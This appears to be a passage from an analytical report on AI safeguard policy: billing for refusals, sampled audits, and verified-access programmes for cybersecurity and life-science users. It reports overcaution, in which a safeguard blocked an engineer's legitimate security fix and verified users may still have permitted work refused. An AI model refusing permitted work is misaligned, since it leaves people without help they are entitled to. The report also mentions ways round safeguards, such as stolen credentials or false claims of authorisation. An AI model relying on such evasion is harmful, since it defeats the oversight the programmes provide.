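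An auditor would also need something to check the request against. For an anonymous user there is often nothing, so sampled audits mainly suit customers who have agreed to keep records. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that because audits sometimes accuse honest people, the best amount of auditing is just enough to deter gaming. They also find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while society would be better off with more frequent checks and milder penalties. This is a reason to start with warnings when the evidence is weak.

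### Should blocked requests cost money?

Charging for blocked requests makes every attempt more expensive, even when the sender is unknown. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It limits the charge to categories where it measures few false positives, such as biology.

The charge for a refusal depends on the length of the text. Anthropic's sample refusal has 412 input tokens, the pieces of text that models process. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, this refusal would cost about 0.4 cents if its category were billed, and 10,000 like it would cost about $41. This won't stop a determined individual, but it adds up for a campaign that sends millions of messages. A refusal late in a conversation of 200,000 tokens would cost $2, so an honest researcher with long documents can pay far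 more for one mistake than an attacker pays for a short probe.

After a fallback, Anthropic's developer service can send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so the customer doesn't pay for the same refusal on every turn.

Harmless users can also bear most of the charges even when the false-positive rate is low. In the earlier example with 100 harmful requests in a million, a classifier with 99.9% specificity was right about only 8% of its flags, so harmless users would pay for the other 92%. The share of correct flags could be much higher for reasoning extraction if industrial campaigns send a lot of that traffic. Cybersecurity refusals before any output are free, which is sensible because Anthropic acknowledges that benign security work can trigger them.

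### Verified access and its cost to honest users

Verification makes a false purpose harder to claim. Anyone can type "I'm authorised to test this system", but forging a business registration or professional accreditation takes more work. Verification also gives the developer an identifiable customer whom it can audit and who has something to lose.

OpenAI launched its programme for security professionals in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was shifting from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of another specialised model.

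Anthropic sells one model under two names, with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through trusted access programmes. The same message can therefore get a different response depending on who sends it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
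| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on power grids and similar systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

In-house and government red teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This gives an auditor a record to check, as a patient's chart does in a hospital. Security rules also apply, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief could use a stolen key. Stolen or borrowed credentials are still an obvious way around verification, because a verified account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one.

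Honest users bear most of the burden. An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company uses this information only to confirm who people are, but TechRadar reports that some users worry about what else might happen to it. The programme also requires Anthropic to retain customers' data by default, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted work refused or blocked.

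Researchers in the life sciences face similar limits. Anthropic's programme for them admits organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with existing service agreements, and OpenAI concedes that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers match controls to each tool's risk, and that platforms hosting these tools maintain equity and access. Admitting only established institutions is easy to administer but excludes capable researchers who don't belong to one.

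In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer angrily describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were working on. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to the wait, the ID check and the loss of data retention exemptions, and switched to GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, which confirmed the problem and helped fix it. The complaint about data seems too broad, since Anthropic lets organisations that already have certain exemptions use the programme internally without data retention. Anthropic also says everyday work of this kind shouldn't need verification, so the block was probably either a false positive or part of the safety margin.

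The engineer adds that criminals can use models without safeguards. The argument is strong for this task, because a freely available model completed it, so the block prevented little harm. It is weaker for attacks that only the most capable models can carry out, which Anthropic says it is most concerned about.

Even a well-run programme suits some honest users better than others. If an application takes four hours and each block wastes 15 minutes, a verified user recovers the time after avoiding 16 blocks. A professional tester may reach that number in a week, while a developer who runs into the safeguards twice a year would need eight years. Anthropic's two programmes would not help the nurse with the warfarin question, because they cover cybersecurity and life sciences research.
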